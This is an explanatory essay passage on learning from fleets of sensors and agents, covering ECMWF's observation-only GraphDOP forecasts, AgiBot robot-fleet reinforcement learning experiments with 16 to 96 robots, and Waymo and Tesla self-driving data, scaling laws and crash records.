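ECMWF's GraphDOP goes further and trains only on observations, without reanalysis. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares its forecasts for June 2022 with those of the IFS at the same resolution. High in the atmosphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP was about as accurate as the IFS for the first 24 to 36 hours and less accurate after that. Near the ground, its temperature error started at 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the IFS, and stayed lower until the fourth day. Its wind forecasts there were better for all ten days. Its errors were higher in winter months,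 perhaps partly because the training data included no snow observations.

By November 2026, the family of models that includes GraphDOP had a live prototype. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes two versions that run every day, each starting from the latest 30 hours of observations from only some of the available sensors. The software processes new observations every ten minutes, so half-hourly forecasts are possible in principle. The prototype does not yet replace the IFS or AIFS. Its forecasts depend even more directly on the sensors, and gaps in the observations are harder to fill without an earlier forecast to use.

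### Taking sensors away

Forecasters measure the value of a group of sensors by forecasting the same period twice, once with all the observations and once without that group. ECMWF did this for three months of 2019, removing every aircraft report from its physics-based system. The effect was largest in the northern hemisphere at about airliner cruising height, where 12-hour forecasts became almost 10% worse for temperature and 13% worse for wind.

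The pandemic then grounded much of the world's air traffic. Weather reports from aircraft fell by about 75% between mid-March and mid-April 2020 and recovered to almost half their normal number by July, according to Ingleby (2021), in *Aircraft data, Covid-19 and global weather forecasting*. Yet Ingleby, Candy and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of COVID-19 on weather forecasts*, found no obvious fall in forecast accuracy.

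The missing reports could still have been valuable, because forecast accuracy varies from year to year and new satellite data partly replaced them. ECMWF's *Coordinated response mitigates loss of aircraft-based weather data* (2020) mentions wind measurements from the Aeolus satellite, which the centre had begun to use in January. Nobody could compare the 2020 forecasts with forecasts for the same days made with the usual number of aircraft reports. The 2019 experiment is better evidence because it made that kind of comparison.

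Adding more aircraft brings diminishing returns. In an experiment on short-range forecasts, removing 80% of aircraft observations harmed the forecasts less than 80% as much as removing them all, according to Inside Science's *When COVID-19 Emptied the Skies This Spring*. James, one of the researchers, suggested that a core group of flights provides most of the benefit, so removing the first tenth of the data might have almost no effect, while removing the last tenth could be much worse.

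Weather stations can be redundant too. The AI model in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) performed almost identically when the researchers withheld a random 30% of its stations, and only slightly worse without half of them. But the model kept all its other inputs, and because random removal leaves some stations in most areas, losing every station in one region could do more harm.

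Losing a whole type of sensor is usually more serious. When Allen and colleagues retrained Aardvark's first network without any satellite data, its estimates became much worse for every variable. Of the three satellite sources they removed individually, losing the low-orbit instruments that measure temperature and humidity did the most damage.

The doubling of errors is another reason to expect diminishing returns. Halving the starting error would extend a forecast of given accuracy by one day, but would take four times as many observations if their errors averaged out as independent errors do. Five more days would take about 1,000 times as many observations. Real sensors don't follow this rule exactly, because the first buoy in an empty stretch of ocean improves forecasts far more than another thermometer in Paris.

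Recent cuts to US weather balloons provide a less controlled test. In March 2025, the National Weather Service ended or reduced launches at eight northern sites, out of about 100 that normally launched twice a day (ABC News, *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*). Large parts of the central and western United States were later missing their morning launches too (Gerard, 2026, *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*). The service ordered its offices to return to the normal schedule in autumn 2026.

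In a letter published by the Office of Representative Amo (2026), members of Congress connected the cuts to tornadoes near Kansas City on 13 April. No balloons had been launched upstream of eastern Kansas beforehand, and the tornado watch came only 30 minutes before the first tornado touched down. The missing balloons may have contributed to the delay, but one storm isn't enough to establish that. Forecasters would have to take a period with complete data, remove the corresponding balloon data, and measure how much the forecasts change.

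### Choosing where to measure

Most weather sensors follow fixed schedules or go wherever a ship or airliner was already going. But forecasters have limited control over when and where some of them take measurements. US weather offices often launch extra balloons when a hurricane or an outbreak of severe storms is approaching. In 2026, the company WindBorne steered a balloon without an engine into the eye of a typhoon (Udinmwen, 2026, *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye*).

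A frozen model can help with such decisions. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, held the model's weights fixed and calculated how a slight change in each input would affect its forecast. For a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, the one-day forecast depended mostly on satellite readings just west of the island, while the two- and three-day forecasts depended on readings further west. A similar calculation before a storm could suggest where an extra balloon would be most useful.

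The balloon gives forecasters information about the typhoon but doesn't affect it, because the network's actuators only move sensors. This is not much of a handicap for forecasting, because the task is to predict what the atmosphere will do if nobody interferes, which is what most of the training records show. But predicting the effect of a large cloud-seeding programme might require trying it.

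## Robot fleets: 16 and 96 robots that share one policy

A fleet of robots can try actions and observe the results, unlike a weather balloon, which can't change the typhoon it measures. Google's researchers spent years exploring this with groups of robot arms that practised grasping objects. In their 2018 system, QT-Opt, the arms worked at their own pace and sent records of their attempts to a central computer, which trained a Q-function, a neural network that estimates how well an action will turn out in a given situation. The arms used it to choose their next actions. A 2021 successor, MT-Opt, extended the method from grasping to several tasks, and a later Google fleet learned to sort waste in office buildings. However, QT-Opt and MT-Opt learned largely from scratch and mostly handled short tasks.

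Newer fleets start from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers train it on images and text from the internet and on recordings of people operating robots. The model can attempt many tasks but often fails at them, so the fleet is used to make it reliable. AgiBot, a robot manufacturer, took part in three experiments of this kind in 2026. The company has a commercial interest in showing that more robots help, but the papers include enough detail to check several of their claims.

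### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy with 16 two-armed robots. Four of the robots did grocery tasks, such as putting a named item on a shelf or in a freezer. The other twelve, in groups of three, brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes into a box. Each of these longer tasks takes three to five minutes and has five to eight steps.

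Before the live training, the team trained the policy on 652.5 hours of recordings. About half of these, 336.6 hours, were successful demonstrations by human experts. Another 128 hours came from earlier versions of the policy, including their failures. In the remaining 188 hours, people deliberately explored ways the tasks can go wrong. So the fixed dataset already contained some experience in the strict sense, because robots had produced part of it by acting.

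The live training lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. It worked as a loop:

1. Each robot attempts its task with the current policy. A person can take over if the robot needs help.
2. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the complete record to a shared buffer, including whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A central computer updates the policy, taking about half of its training examples from this buffer and half from the older recordings.
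4. After every 50 training steps, the computer sends the new weights to all the robots, which switch to them between attempts.

In a separate eight-hour run, a finished attempt typically became available for training after 41 seconds, and new weights took 38 seconds to reach a robot. A mistake at the tea table could therefore start to affect the policy on all 16 robots within minutes.

The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The policy chooses a new set of movements about once a second, so a five-minute attempt contains about 300 decisions but only one reward. To work out which decisions mattered, the computer also trains a critic, which does the same job as Google's Q-function. The critic learns by working backwards from the outcome. If attempts usually succeed once the tea leaves are in the pot, it gives a high value to actions that put them there, even in an attempt that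 failed later because the robot dropped a cup. The policy can therefore improve from failed attempts, which it couldn't do if it only imitated successes.

Many of the recorded actions are poor, so their average value underestimates what a good policy could achieve. Suppose the buffer holds five actions from similar situations, and the critic gives four of them a 20% chance of success and the fifth a 90% chance. The average is 34%, but a policy that learned to choose the fifth action would succeed 90% of the time. The critic therefore learns the whole range of values, and the method uses one near the top to estimate the value of a situation. If the values are widely spread, which suggests that the critic is uncertain, the method uses a lower one to avoid overestimating.

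The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, while staying fairly close to the human demonstrations. In the ideal case, its new probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to

π₀(*a* | *s*) · e^(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*λ*),

where π₀ is the policy trained on demonstrations, *Q* is the critic's rating, and *λ* controls how far the policy may move. The team set *λ* to 2, so an action rated 1 gains a factor of about 1.65 over an action rated 0. This is a mild preference, but it applies to hundreds of decisions in every attempt.

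The table compares the result with four other policies. The grocery scores are success rates. In the long tasks, graders scored each step 1 for success, 0.5 for a small imperfection or a single retry, and 0 for failure.

| Training method | Live fleet data | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | None | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | About 60 robot-hours | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
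| RECAP | About 120 robot-hours | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed dataset | None | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, then live training | About 60 robot-hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The score of 0.91 on the long tasks includes partial credit for completed steps, so it isn't the percentage of attempts that succeeded. A robot that fails one step out of seven and does the rest perfectly scores 0.86, even if the customer gets no tea because of the failed step.

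The improvement from 0.68 to 0.79 required no live training, but it can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the imitation policy never trained on the other 316 hours of recordings, which included all the failures. The further improvement to 0.91 came after live practice that added less than a tenth to the existing data. This practice was evidently much more useful per hour than the older recordings, though it also included human corrections and extra training steps.

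The other two methods gained less from fleet data. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and the policy learns to imitate the corrections. With about the same amount of live data, it scored 0.73 on the long tasks and did slightly worse on the tea task than the policy it started from. RECAP estimates which recorded actions were better than usual and trains the policy to favour them, in separate rounds rather than continuously. With twice as much fleet data, it scored 0.77.

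Even with Wang and colleagues' own method, the benefit of live training depended on the critic. When they replaced it with one that learned a single value for each situation instead of a range, live training raised the long-task score only from 0.72 to 0.78, half the gain with the original critic.

All the live training used 16 robots, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller fleet would have done as well with more time. One robot could have collected 60 hours of practice in about eight working days, but someone would have had to move it between tasks, such as from the tea table to the freezer.

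### One, two and four robots

An earlier AgiBot experiment, *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), did vary the size of the fleet. It used a similar loop with HG-DAgger, so the robots learned from human corrections. On the grocery tasks, *SOP* trained a policy with one, two or four robots for up to three hours and measured how long it took to reach an 80% success rate. The last column multiplies that time by the number of robots.

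| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Pan and colleagues describe the speed-up as approximately linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one and needed about 65% more total robot time to reach the same level. Most fleet experiments lack this comparison with a single robot. In this one, the four robots' only advantage up to 80% success was speed.

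The comparison is a little unfair to the larger fleet, because the central computer apparently had four processors regardless of the number of robots. With one robot, it had 2.4 times as long to train before the policy reached 80%, so it could learn more from each attempt. We also don't know how good the single robot's policy would have become with as much data as the larger fleet had, because the single robot stopped after three hours, and four robots collected up to 12 robot-hours in that time.

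The same paper has stronger evidence that the kind of data matters. For a model trained on half of the usual demonstrations, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of live training raised success from 57.1% to 80.0%. If all four robots took part, that was up to 12 robot-hours, less than a sixth of the time spent on the extra demonstrations. The corrections covered situations that the policy's own actions led to. The DAgger bounds describe this advantage, which comes from acting and is also available to a single robot.

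### Up to 96 robots

Human corrections are a problem for a growing fleet, because more robots need more people to watch them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, looked for a way to keep improving a policy without them. They used demonstrations and then HG-DAgger to get a reasonable starting policy for each of five tasks. After that, the robots had to learn from their own successes and failures:

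1. The robots attempt the task without help. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful attempts go into a store that all the robots share.
3. After a failure, the computer takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It then searches the stored successes for similar moments.
4. It selects the ten best matches, adds a second before and after each, and trains the policy on those movements more often.

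For example, a robot might knock over the lid while closing a phone box. The search could then find ten occasions when a robot, usually a different one, reached the same point and put the lid on properly. The policy trains more on those successful movements and never imitates the failed one.

The search tolerates differences in speed, because a robot that fails may have moved faster or slower than one that succeeded. It compares the two sequences frame by frame and allows the successful one to advance by one or two frames at a time. To save computation, the system checks only every third frame.

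Each short stretch of successful movement has a priority, *w*, and the computer selects stretches for training in proportion to it. After a search, the priority changes to

*w*(new) = 0.88 · *w*(old) + overlap,

where the overlap is 1 if the stretch lies entirely inside a match and 0 if it lies outside all of them. New stretches start at 0.5. One match raises the priority to 1.44, while a stretch without a match falls to 0.44, so the first becomes 3.3 times as likely to be used. A stretch that matched every failure would approach a priority of 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. If the robots stop making a certain mistake, the priority of its remedy gradually declines and training moves on to other mistakes.

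Yu and colleagues tested each policy in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. The success rates, using the largest fleet for each task, were:

| Task | Robots | Starting policy | After fleet training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
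| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| **Mean** | | **81.0%** | **97.3%** |

The results are impressive, particularly for packing a phone, a task of two to three minutes in which the robot puts a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and the phone into a box and closes it. The two test robots were the same model as the others, so the trials show that the skills transfer between individual machines, but they did not test transfer between different designs.

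Six people who operated the robots remotely averaged about 81% success on the same tasks, but they varied a lot. On phone packaging, the worst operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the two best succeeded in 19 each. The fleet's policy was clearly better than the average operator but not clearly better than the best ones.

### When a small fleet makes the policy worse

Yu and colleagues trained several fleets for phone packaging, all starting from the policy that succeeded 79.2% of the time:

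| Robots | Success after fleet training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, practice made the policy worse. It also lowered success from 81.7% to 75.0% with eight robots on the stool, and from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots on phone charging. On the other two tasks, the smallest fleets also ended slightly below the starting policy, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

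Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect a wide enough variety of successes to match its failures. Forgetting is another likely cause of the decline. This stage of training used no human demonstrations or corrections from the earlier stages, so a policy could lose skills that its new data didn't cover. Including the old examples might have prevented some of the decline.

The robots failed in a similar but more extreme way when they learned from human corrections. On the stool task, training with corrections on a single robot reduced success from 63.3% to 1.7%. Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because without any new data the policy would have stayed at 63.3%. The policy had probably adapted to one robot, one workstation and one operator's habits, and then failed on the two test robots. In the grocery experiment, a single robot reached 80.5% with a method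 that kept mixing in old demonstrations. The problem may therefore be less the use of one robot than training only on that robot's recent data.

When the policy learned from human corrections, adding robots helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. The success rate for phone charging was 59.2% with four or eight robots, and for phone packaging it rose only from 65.0% to 67.5% between eight and 16. On the stool task, it was 80.0% with four or eight robots and fell to 63.3% with 16. The operators may have had too many robots to watch, or their corrections may have been inconsistent. Policies that learned from the robots' own successes kept improving at fleet sizes where those that learned from corrections had stopped, but the two methods started from different policies, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

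### More robots or more data

The 96-robot fleet did better than the 16-robot fleet at phone packaging, but it also collected roughly six times as much data, because each robot had the same amount of time. Nobody ran the 16 robots for longer. The 96 robots provided about 660 robot-hours in one day, excluding a lunch break, and 16 robots could have provided as many in six such days. If the 16 robots had then also reached 98.3%, the larger fleet would only have saved time.

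The larger fleets also had more computing and storage. Yu and colleagues used one training process for every four robots, and each process kept a rolling window of 350,000 frames, or about 3.2 hours of successful movement at 30 frames a second. A 16-robot fleet could therefore keep about 13 hours of successes in its active store and a 96-robot fleet about 78. For a fair test, the smaller fleet would need six times as long to practise and as much storage as the larger one. Without the extra storage, it would discard its early successes before it had collected the later ones.

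Such a test would also show how much the variety of robots matters. Robots of the same model differ slightly in their cameras, joints and calibration. Ninety-six robots cover more of these differences in one day than 16 could in six days, which might help the policy work on an unfamiliar robot. But the smaller fleet could go through many more rounds of failure and improvement in six days than the larger fleet could in one. We can't tell from the published results which effect is larger.

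The experiment gives a rough estimate of *α*, the exponent in Patel's power law, which measures how quickly mistakes fall as agents are added. The failure rate at phone packaging fell from 13.3% with 16 robots to 5.0% with 64 and 1.7% with 96. The drop from 16 to 64 robots gives an *α* of about 0.7, and the drop from 16 to 96 gives about 1.2. The larger estimate is fragile because the difference between 64 and 96 robots could be luck. The 64-robot policy failed six times in 120 trials, and the 96-robot policy failed twice.

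An *α* near 1 would strongly support Patel's argument, since ten times as many agents would make about a tenth as many mistakes. But these robots all practised the same task in one building, so a success at one workstation was directly useful at the others. Workers in different companies, or cars on different roads, would have less in common. The estimate also combines the effect of more robots with that of more data.

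The learning method mattered as much as a large increase in fleet size. When Yu and colleagues turned off the search for matching successes and trained on all the stored successes equally, 16 robots reached a 64.2% success rate on phone packaging, which was 22.5 percentage points lower than with the search and lower than the starting policy. By comparison, increasing the fleet from 16 to 96 robots added 11.6 points. Success also fell to 57.5% without the extra second before and after each match, and to 75.0% when the robots received new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500.

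The 120 trials measure how reliably one trained policy works, but they don't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training. An unlucky training run could explain some of the differences between settings, but it probably isn't the main explanation for a 22.5-point drop.

The closest single-robot comparison is RLT, a method that keeps most of the model frozen and learns small adjustments to its movements. Yu and colleagues trained it on one robot, with a person correcting it during difficult parts. On phone packaging it reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts, almost as good as the 16 robots that practised without corrections. On phone charging it reached only 75.8%, compared with 97.5% for a fleet of 16. A few human corrections at difficult points can replace a lot of fleet practice on some tasks, but not all.

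### People and repairs

The robots chose their own movements in the 96-robot run, but operators still had to judge the results to provide the reward, and put the phones, cables and boxes back. The fleet made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30. It stopped between 12:00 and 13:00 because the operators were at lunch. Outside that hour, an average of 65 robots were working.

Judging an attempt takes less skill than demonstrating the right movement, so this is progress over human corrections. The bottleneck remains, because the number of labels and resets still grows with the number of attempts. A robot packing real products in a factory might need fewer artificial resets, since the next empty box would arrive anyway, but a person or machine would still have to check the finished boxes.

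During the day, 22 of the 96 robots had a total of 30 faults, with causes including network interruptions and problems with batteries and joints. The fleet lost 8.3 robot-hours, or 1.3% of the total, because the other robots could continue while one restarted. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every robot had waited for the slowest before each update. Unlike copies of a program in a data centre, robots in a physical network pause often and unevenly, so they can't all work in step.

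### Simulation instead of a fleet

Simulated robots don't need repairs, and software can reset their surroundings instantly. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, a 2021 essay by a member of Google's robotics staff, gives this as a reason to do research in simulation. The essay also mentions safety during learning and the difficulty of maintaining thousands of machines that wear down at different rates.

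The roboticist Kyle Vedder goes further and expects simulation to do most of the work that fleets do in the AgiBot experiments. The argument of Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models acquired broad abilities by imitating enormous amounts of text, and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning in practice environments.
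2. Robot models are still at the imitation stage, and they have no equivalent of the internet to imitate.
3. Imitation alone will leave them unreliable, and people can't correct a robot by hand for every new task.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore has to provide the reliability, and the best place for it is a simulation built from real situations, after which the policy returns to a real robot.

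The AgiBot results support the first half of this. All three experiments began with a large pretrained model, and Pan and colleagues found that more pretraining data led to a better policy even after live training. Policies pretrained on an eighth or a half of their largest dataset, which contained about 160 hours of recordings, ended up performing worse than those pretrained on all of it. Live practice refined what the model could already do but didn't make up for weaker pretraining. Vedder also points out that GPT-6 Astra, which trained partly on videos filmed from a person's viewpoint and on recordings of remotely operated robots, can control a robot on basic tasks without further training.

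There is good evidence that simulation works for training robots to walk. The robotics company Figure trained a walking policy on what it called years of simulated demonstrations, collected in a few hours. The policy then worked on the real robot without changes, according to Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. *From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis on this kind of training, reports transfers across six robot platforms within weeks. A fleet of 96 robots would take a long time to match Figure's simulated practice, since at 660 robot-hours a day it needs about 13 days to collect one year of continuous experience.

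But the approach works less well for many other tasks, as Lee notes. The reason is the sim-to-real gap, which Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines as the mismatch between what happens next in the simulator and what happens next in reality:

*x*(sim, *t* + 1) = *f*(sim)(*x*, *u*, *e*), *x*(real, *t* + 1) = *f*(real)(*x*, *u*).

Here *x* is the current situation, *u* is the robot's action, and *e* is the simulator's settings, such as the mass of an object. Suppose a robot pushes the lid of a phone box and the simulated lid slides 10 millimetres, but the real one slides 8 because the cardboard is rougher. If the lid needs to be within a millimetre of the right position, a policy that works in simulation will miss. Engineers can train with many friction values so that the policy learns to check and adjust, but that helps only if they know that friction matters and the simulator represents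 it reasonably well.

Walking may transfer better because it depends mainly on the robot's own body, which the manufacturer can measure, and on fairly predictable ground. Folding a T-shirt or pushing a flexible cable into a box depends on objects that are harder to model. Phone charging, which improved more than any other task in Yu and colleagues' experiment, requires pushing a plug precisely into a socket, so a small simulator error could matter as much there as with the lid.

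Building a simulation that captures the properties that determine success also takes a lot of human work, according to Lorica's *I changed my mind about world models* (2026). World Labs, which bought the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, hopes to reduce that work by turning recordings of real robots and rooms into many controllable simulations. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes this as a way to find failures earlier and with fewer expensive physical tests. World Labs has an obvious interest in the idea, and the method still requires real recordings.

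The 96-robot experiment weakens the third step of Vedder's argument, because it offers an alternative to both simulation and continual human corrections. After the initial training, the robots improved without new human movements to copy. But each task needed its own policy and thousands of labels and resets. With simulation, most of the human work is building a good model of the task, and additional attempts then require little more than computing. A real fleet doesn't need anyone to model details such as the friction of cardboard, but someone has to reset the task after every attempt, for example by putting the phone back.

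## Self-driving cars: does the larger fleet drive better?

Unlike the phone-packing robots, a car can start its next trip without anyone resetting the scene, and customers do much of the driving for their own reasons. Tesla has sold millions of cars that can send recordings back to the company. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs a few thousand robotaxis with more elaborate sensors. If the number of machines determined how capable a system becomes, Tesla should be far ahead.

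### The two fleets in late 2026

According to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas in October 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. California's regulator recorded 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September, although the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

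Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's, with roughly 1,000 cars according to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its cars on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor by the end of September. The newsletter is critical of Tesla but draws on the crash reports companies have to file with NHTSA. Waymo's cars drive nearly 2 million miles in about half a week.

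Most Teslas on the road belong to customers. Many of these owners use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while they watch and take over when necessary. Tesla therefore has far more cars that can collect data than Waymo, which has far more experience of driving with nobody at the wheel.

### From a hard brake to a software update

Neither company's cars change their weights while they drive. A car with several cameras records much more video than it could send over a mobile connection, and most of it shows an ordinary lane. The software therefore saves a short clip only when certain events trigger it, such as the driver braking hard or taking over from the system. In what Tesla calls shadow mode, the software plans a path without controlling the car. A large difference between its plan and the driver's actions can also trigger a recording.

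Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI team, said in 2021 that the company had written 221 triggers for a project to replace radar with cameras. The resulting dataset had a million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would together drive that many hours in four minutes.

Suppose engineers find that the software brakes for pictures of people on the sides of buses. The usual way to fix such a mistake is roughly this:

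1. They write a trigger for similar scenes and send it to the cars, which upload the clips that match.
2. People and large offline models label the clips. The offline models can use later frames to work out what an object was.
3. A data centre trains a new version of the driving software on the old and new examples.
4. Engineers run the new version on recorded and simulated scenes, including past failures, and then on roads with test drivers.
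5. A small group of cars receives the update first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.

Rare events are hard to find this way because false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose an object falls off a lorry in front of a car once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a trigger catches 90% of these events but also goes off by mistake once in 1,000 hours. A million hours would then yield nine useful clips and 1,000 useless ones. Ten times as many cars would produce ten times as many of both, so a bigger fleet also needs better triggers or more people to sort the clips.

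There are good reasons not to let each car learn by itself. If 4,000 cars all adjusted their own weights, the company would have 4,000 different driving models, and a safety test of one would reveal little about the others. A car also often has no information about what it should have done, and training on today's roads could overwrite what it learned on yesterday's.

Cars also can't experiment as freely as robot arms, because an experiment such as running a red light could injure people. Instead, the companies mostly choose which clips to request from the cars and let the software make mistakes in simulation.

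### What the next doubling would bring

Waymo's researchers have studied how this type of model improves with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of 0.9 million to 118 million weights on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a traffic scene, as positions and speeds instead of camera images, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

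When data, model size and compute grew together, the prediction error followed a power law with a floor:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞.

Here *C* is the amount of compute, *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Some error may remain because people on the road are partly unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that *L*∞ also reflects their limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, in which case better data could lower it.

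They then fine-tuned the models to drive a simulated car through 30-second scenes. A run counted as a failure if the car collided with something, or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures also became rarer as training compute increased. This is encouraging, because a model that predicts human driving well doesn't necessarily drive well. However, the experiments covered too narrow a range of compute to establish a law relating failures to compute.

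The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples to *C*^0.44, where *C* is the compute budget. To make the best use of twice as much data, a company would need about 4.8 times as much compute (2^(1/0.44)) and a model about 2.7 times as large. If it doubled its fleet and changed nothing else, it would waste some of the new data.

Another result somewhat favors large fleets. At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. But the study's dataset was only 5.6 million miles, and Waymo's robotaxis drive more than 4 million miles a week. Those miles are mostly not human demonstrations like the ones in the study, but clearly neither company is short of ordinary driving.

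A car can also learn from the vehicles around it. Models trained only on other road users' movements still predicted the Waymo car's movements reasonably well. About ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so cars with poorer sensors might learn less from each mile.

A study at the chip company NVIDIA allows a direct estimate of what a doubling is worth. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model that turns camera images into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The last doubling reduced the error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by 2.6%. The curve they fitted, scaled so that the largest error equals 1, is

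error = 0.543 + 1.358 · *h*^(−0.396),

where *h* is the number of hours. According to this curve, the next doubling would reduce the error by about 1.6%, and unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7%. A 5% reduction would take another 273,000 hours.

These returns were poor partly because the model was small. A version with 1.7 times as many weights reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, so enlarging the model helped more than doubling the data.

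When NVIDIA's models drove on simulated highways, they stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, when they averaged about one kilometre between failures. Naumann and colleagues suggest that small errors took the car into situations that human drivers hadn't recorded, which is the weakness of behaviour cloning that DAgger addresses. The models may also have misinterpreted the simulator's images. Waymo's models didn't have to interpret images, which could explain why they kept improving.

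### Choosing clips instead of adding them

In NVIDIA's dataset, 92% of the driving was lane keeping, 5% was turning and 3% was changing lanes. Another year of similar data would mostly show cars staying in their lanes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a systematic way to choose. They grouped ten-second clips, for example by city, and used small training runs to estimate how quickly each group would stop being useful. If *n* is the number of clips from a group, the estimated gain is

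*a*(1 − *e*^(−*n*/*τ*)),

where *a* is the most the group could ever contribute and a larger *τ* means that its clips stay useful for longer. The method always takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain.

Suppose *a* is 5 and *τ* is 100 for Pittsburgh, while *a* is 10 and *τ* is 1,000 for Las Vegas. Las Vegas can contribute more in total, but the first Pittsburgh clip is worth five times as much as the first Las Vegas clip. The method would take about 160 clips from Pittsburgh before taking any from Las Vegas.

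With this selection method, a model trained on 42% fewer clips matched the driving score of one trained on the full dataset.

### What the crash records show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

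Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries. Waymo's own figure, based on more than five times as many miles, is 82%. The agreement makes Waymo's data more credible, though both analyses depend on crash reports that Waymo files.

Waymo also publishes its results by area, which allows a rough test of whether local experience matters:

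| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's injury rate in Austin is about the same as in Phoenix, although it has driven less than a quarter as many miles in Austin. Atlanta's rate is slightly lower than Los Angeles's, but is based on only about seven crashes. Skills from the older cities apparently carried over to the newer ones, which is what pooling should achieve. However, Waymo also prepares for each city before launch, which could explain the pattern too.

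More total miles haven't visibly changed the injury figure either. The reduction was 82% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles and still 82% at 271 million. Both figures are totals since the service began, and expansion into harder areas could hide an improvement. Even so, if the fleet needed more miles, another 100 million should have produced some progress on this measure.

Tesla's driverless record is too short for a similar analysis. In July 2026 the company announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Tesla's driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, and 24 in total by the end of September, according to Motorhead's count of the federal reports.

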